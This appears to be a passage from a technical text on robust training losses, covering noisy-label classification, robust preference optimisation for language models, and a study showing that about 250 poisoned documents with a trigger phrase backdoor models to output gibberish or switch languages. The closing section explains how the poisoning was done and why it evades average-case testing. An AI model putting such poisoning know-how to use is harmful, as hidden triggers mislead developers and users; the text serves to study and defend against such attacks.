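$$\sum_j p_j^{1+\beta} - \Big(1 + \frac1\beta\Big)\,p_y^{\beta},$$

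and it multiplies the score of the observed label by $p_y^\beta$. If the network gives a label the probability 0.01, its weight is 0.63 for $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 for $\beta = 0.5$.

Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, use the S-divergences, a larger family with a second parameter $\lambda$. The weight of the label becomes $p_y^B$ with $B = \beta - \lambda(1-\beta)$, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the density power loss. At $\beta = 0$ their loss is, apart from constants, the older generalised cross-entropy, $(1 - p_y^q)/q$ with $q = B$.

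They trained networks on three standard sets of small images with ten classes each, after replacing a share of the training labels by random wrong ones. For Fashion-MNIST, which consists of pictures of clothing, the accuracies on clean test images were:

| Loss | Clean labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.9% | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| Density power, $\beta = 0.5$ | 89.4% | 77.9% | 66.3% |
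| S-divergence, $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = -1$ | 85.2% | 84.8% | 86.3% |
| Generalised cross-entropy, $q = 0.7$ | 87.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |

With 40% wrong labels, the density power loss hardly helps, and the best S-divergence is about as good as generalised cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, the S-divergence did better than generalised cross-entropy. With 40% wrong labels, it reached 52.7% accuracy at $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = -0.8$, against 46.8% for generalised cross-entropy with $q = 0.7$ and 37.6% for the density power loss with $\beta = 0.5$. Some settings of the S-divergence gave erratic results. With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = -1$, accuracy was 36.9% with 10% wrong labels and 53.9% with 40%.

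These differences probably arise from the class probabilities that each loss leads the network to predict. When 40% of labels are wrong, an image's observed label is the right one with probability 60% and each of the nine others with probability 4.4%. The density power loss is lowest when the network predicts these same probabilities. A wrong label then has weight $0.044^{0.5} = 0.21$ for $\beta = 0.5$, and a large network that trains for long enough can still memorise it. Generalised cross-entropy with $q = 0.7$ is lowest when the network gives the right class a probability of about 99.8%, so each wrong label has a weight of only 0.002. Jana and Ghosh prove that their method recovers the correct class probabilities, but for $\beta < 1$ and $\lambda \neq 0$ their theorem concerns a different quantity from the large-sample limit of the training loss. The sharpened probabilities seem to protect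 the network, even though they are incorrect as probabilities.

They also bound how much random wrong labels can raise the smallest expected loss that the method reaches. For ten classes, $\beta = 1$ and a share $\eta$ of wrong labels, the bound is $9\eta/(9 - 10\eta)$, which is 0.11 at $\eta = 10\%$ and 0.72 at 40%. A perfect classifier and one that gives every class the same probability differ by only 0.9 in this loss, so a bound of 0.72 guarantees very little. The bound also assumes the global minimiser of the expected loss, so it does not account for memorisation.

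Jana and Ghosh again find that bad inputs have bounded influence if the network's gradients are bounded. In their example with one input, the gradient of the class score is bounded for a hidden layer of tanh units and grows linearly for ReLU units. As with sigmoid units, the bound for tanh units no longer holds when there are two or more unbounded inputs. The paper contains no breakdown theorem for classification.

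In another experiment, they slightly altered every training image of handwritten digits to mislead a separately trained network. Under the strongest of four such alterations, training with cross-entropy reached 65% on unaltered images, and most settings of the new loss reached between 57% and 64%. A loss that gives less weight to improbable examples offers little protection when every example contains small errors.

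### Preference data for language models

Developers adjust language models with data in which a person has compared two answers to the same prompt. In *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, training minimises $-\ln\sigma(g)$ over these comparisons, with $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ and

$$g = b\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right].$$

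Here $y_w$ is the answer that the person marked as better and $y_l$ is the other one. $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_0$ give the probabilities under the model during and before this training, and $b > 0$ is a constant. Each comparison contributes to the parameter update with weight $\sigma(-g)$, which is always below 1. If someone has swapped the two answers by mistake and the model has learned the correct preference from other data, $g$ is strongly negative and the weight is close to 1, so more obvious mistakes get more weight.

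Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) prove in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* that the influence of a swapped comparison does not go to zero as $g$ goes to minus infinity for DPO or for four of its variants, including two that others had designed to be robust. Their own loss, Hölder-DPO, comes from the density power divergence and multiplies the weight of each comparison by $\sigma(g)^\gamma$. With their default $\gamma = 2$, the weight of a comparison with $g = -4$ drops from 0.98 to 0.0003. They prove that the influence does go to zero for this loss if the gradients of the model's log probabilities are bounded and change at a bounded rate.

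This guarantee covers swapped labels but not bad prompts or answers, and it does not cover every swapped label. At the start of training $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_0$, so $g$ is 0 for every comparison and all comparisons have the same weight. A swapped comparison loses its weight only when the model has learned the opposite preference from other comparisons. If the two answers are almost equally good, $g$ stays near 0 and the swapped label keeps its influence.

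Fujisawa and colleagues swapped 10 to 40% of the comparisons at random in several datasets:

- In a test with film reviews, GPT-2-large had to continue a text with positive sentiment. Hölder-DPO received higher average scores from a sentiment classifier than the other methods at every share of swapped comparisons.
- On multilingual conversations with 40% swapped, GPT-4 judged the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model to be better than the reference answers in 63.1% of cases after Hölder-DPO and in 58.0% after DPO. For a 12-billion-parameter model the figures were 64.7% and 60.2%.

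The method also estimates the share of swapped comparisons and lists those most likely to be swapped. In the film review test with 40% of comparisons swapped, it estimated 24%, and 93% of the comparisons it listed were swapped. With $\gamma = 6$, the estimate improved to 41%, but the precision of the list fell to 83%.

The estimated share of mislabelled comparisons was about 25% in a widely used Anthropic dataset on helpful and harmless answers. Removing the suspected comparisons improved all the methods tested, and DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original. In many of the removed comparisons, both answers help with a request that a model should refuse. People may reasonably disagree about which of two such answers is better, so an improbable comparison is not necessarily a mistake, and the weight that suppresses errors also suppresses minority judgements.

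*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) protects against wrong labels rather than ignoring improbable ones. It uses rankings of several answers and minimises the worst expected loss over all ranking distributions within a given total variation distance of the observed ranking. This adds a correction to the usual loss, based on the ranking that is least probable under the current model, which discourages very confident preferences. In the paper's experiments, the method largely preserved performance with clean labels and improved it with noisy ones.

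### A constant number of bad documents

All these experiments contaminate a fixed share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and on twice that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. These documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. With three random seeds for each setting, they trained 72 models.

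The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens of the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of those of the largest. Without the trigger, the models still wrote coherent text.

In smaller experiments, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Phrases similar to the trigger had almost no effect, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that the number of examples mattered in the same way when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

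If this pattern continued at all sizes, training would not be qualitatively robust. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, 250 documents make up a share smaller than $\varepsilon$ of a large enough dataset, so the poisoned data source is within $\varepsilon$ of the clean one in the Prokhorov metric. Yet the model's response to the trigger changes completely. If we measure the distance between two models by the largest difference in their output over all prompts, no $\varepsilon$ satisfies Hampel's definition. The experiments can't establish that training lacks qualitative robustness, since they end at 13 billion parameters and the network grows along with the data.

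From the smallest model tested to the largest, the share of bad data falls by a factor of about 22 while the effect stays roughly the same, so the effect per unit of contamination grows about 22-fold. For kernel methods with a Lipschitz loss, by contrast, the number of bad points needed for a given effect grows with the sample size, even when $\lambda_n = n^{-1/4}$.

The poisoned models would perform almost as well on average as unpoisoned ones. Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the model always answers it with gibberish. The share of failed answers then rises by 0.0001 percentage points, and a random test set of 10,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of containing the trigger. A method can therefore be robust when we measure the distance between models by their average difference, but not when we use their largest difference.

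It is doubtful whether the losses described above would prevent such an attack, and the three papers that propose density power or related losses did not test this. These losses suppress a bad example when good data have made it improbable under the model. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so no good data contradict the poisoned examples, as in the example of a kernel method with two distant inputs. The model can therefore learn the poisoned response without fitting anything else worse, and as the response becomes more probable, the poisoned examples gain weight. A large enough $\beta$ might keep a sequence of random tokens from ever gaining weight, because its initial probability is extremely small. But it could also suppress rare correct facts, which start with a low probability too, and it might not stop a poisoned response in ordinary language, which may start with a higher one.
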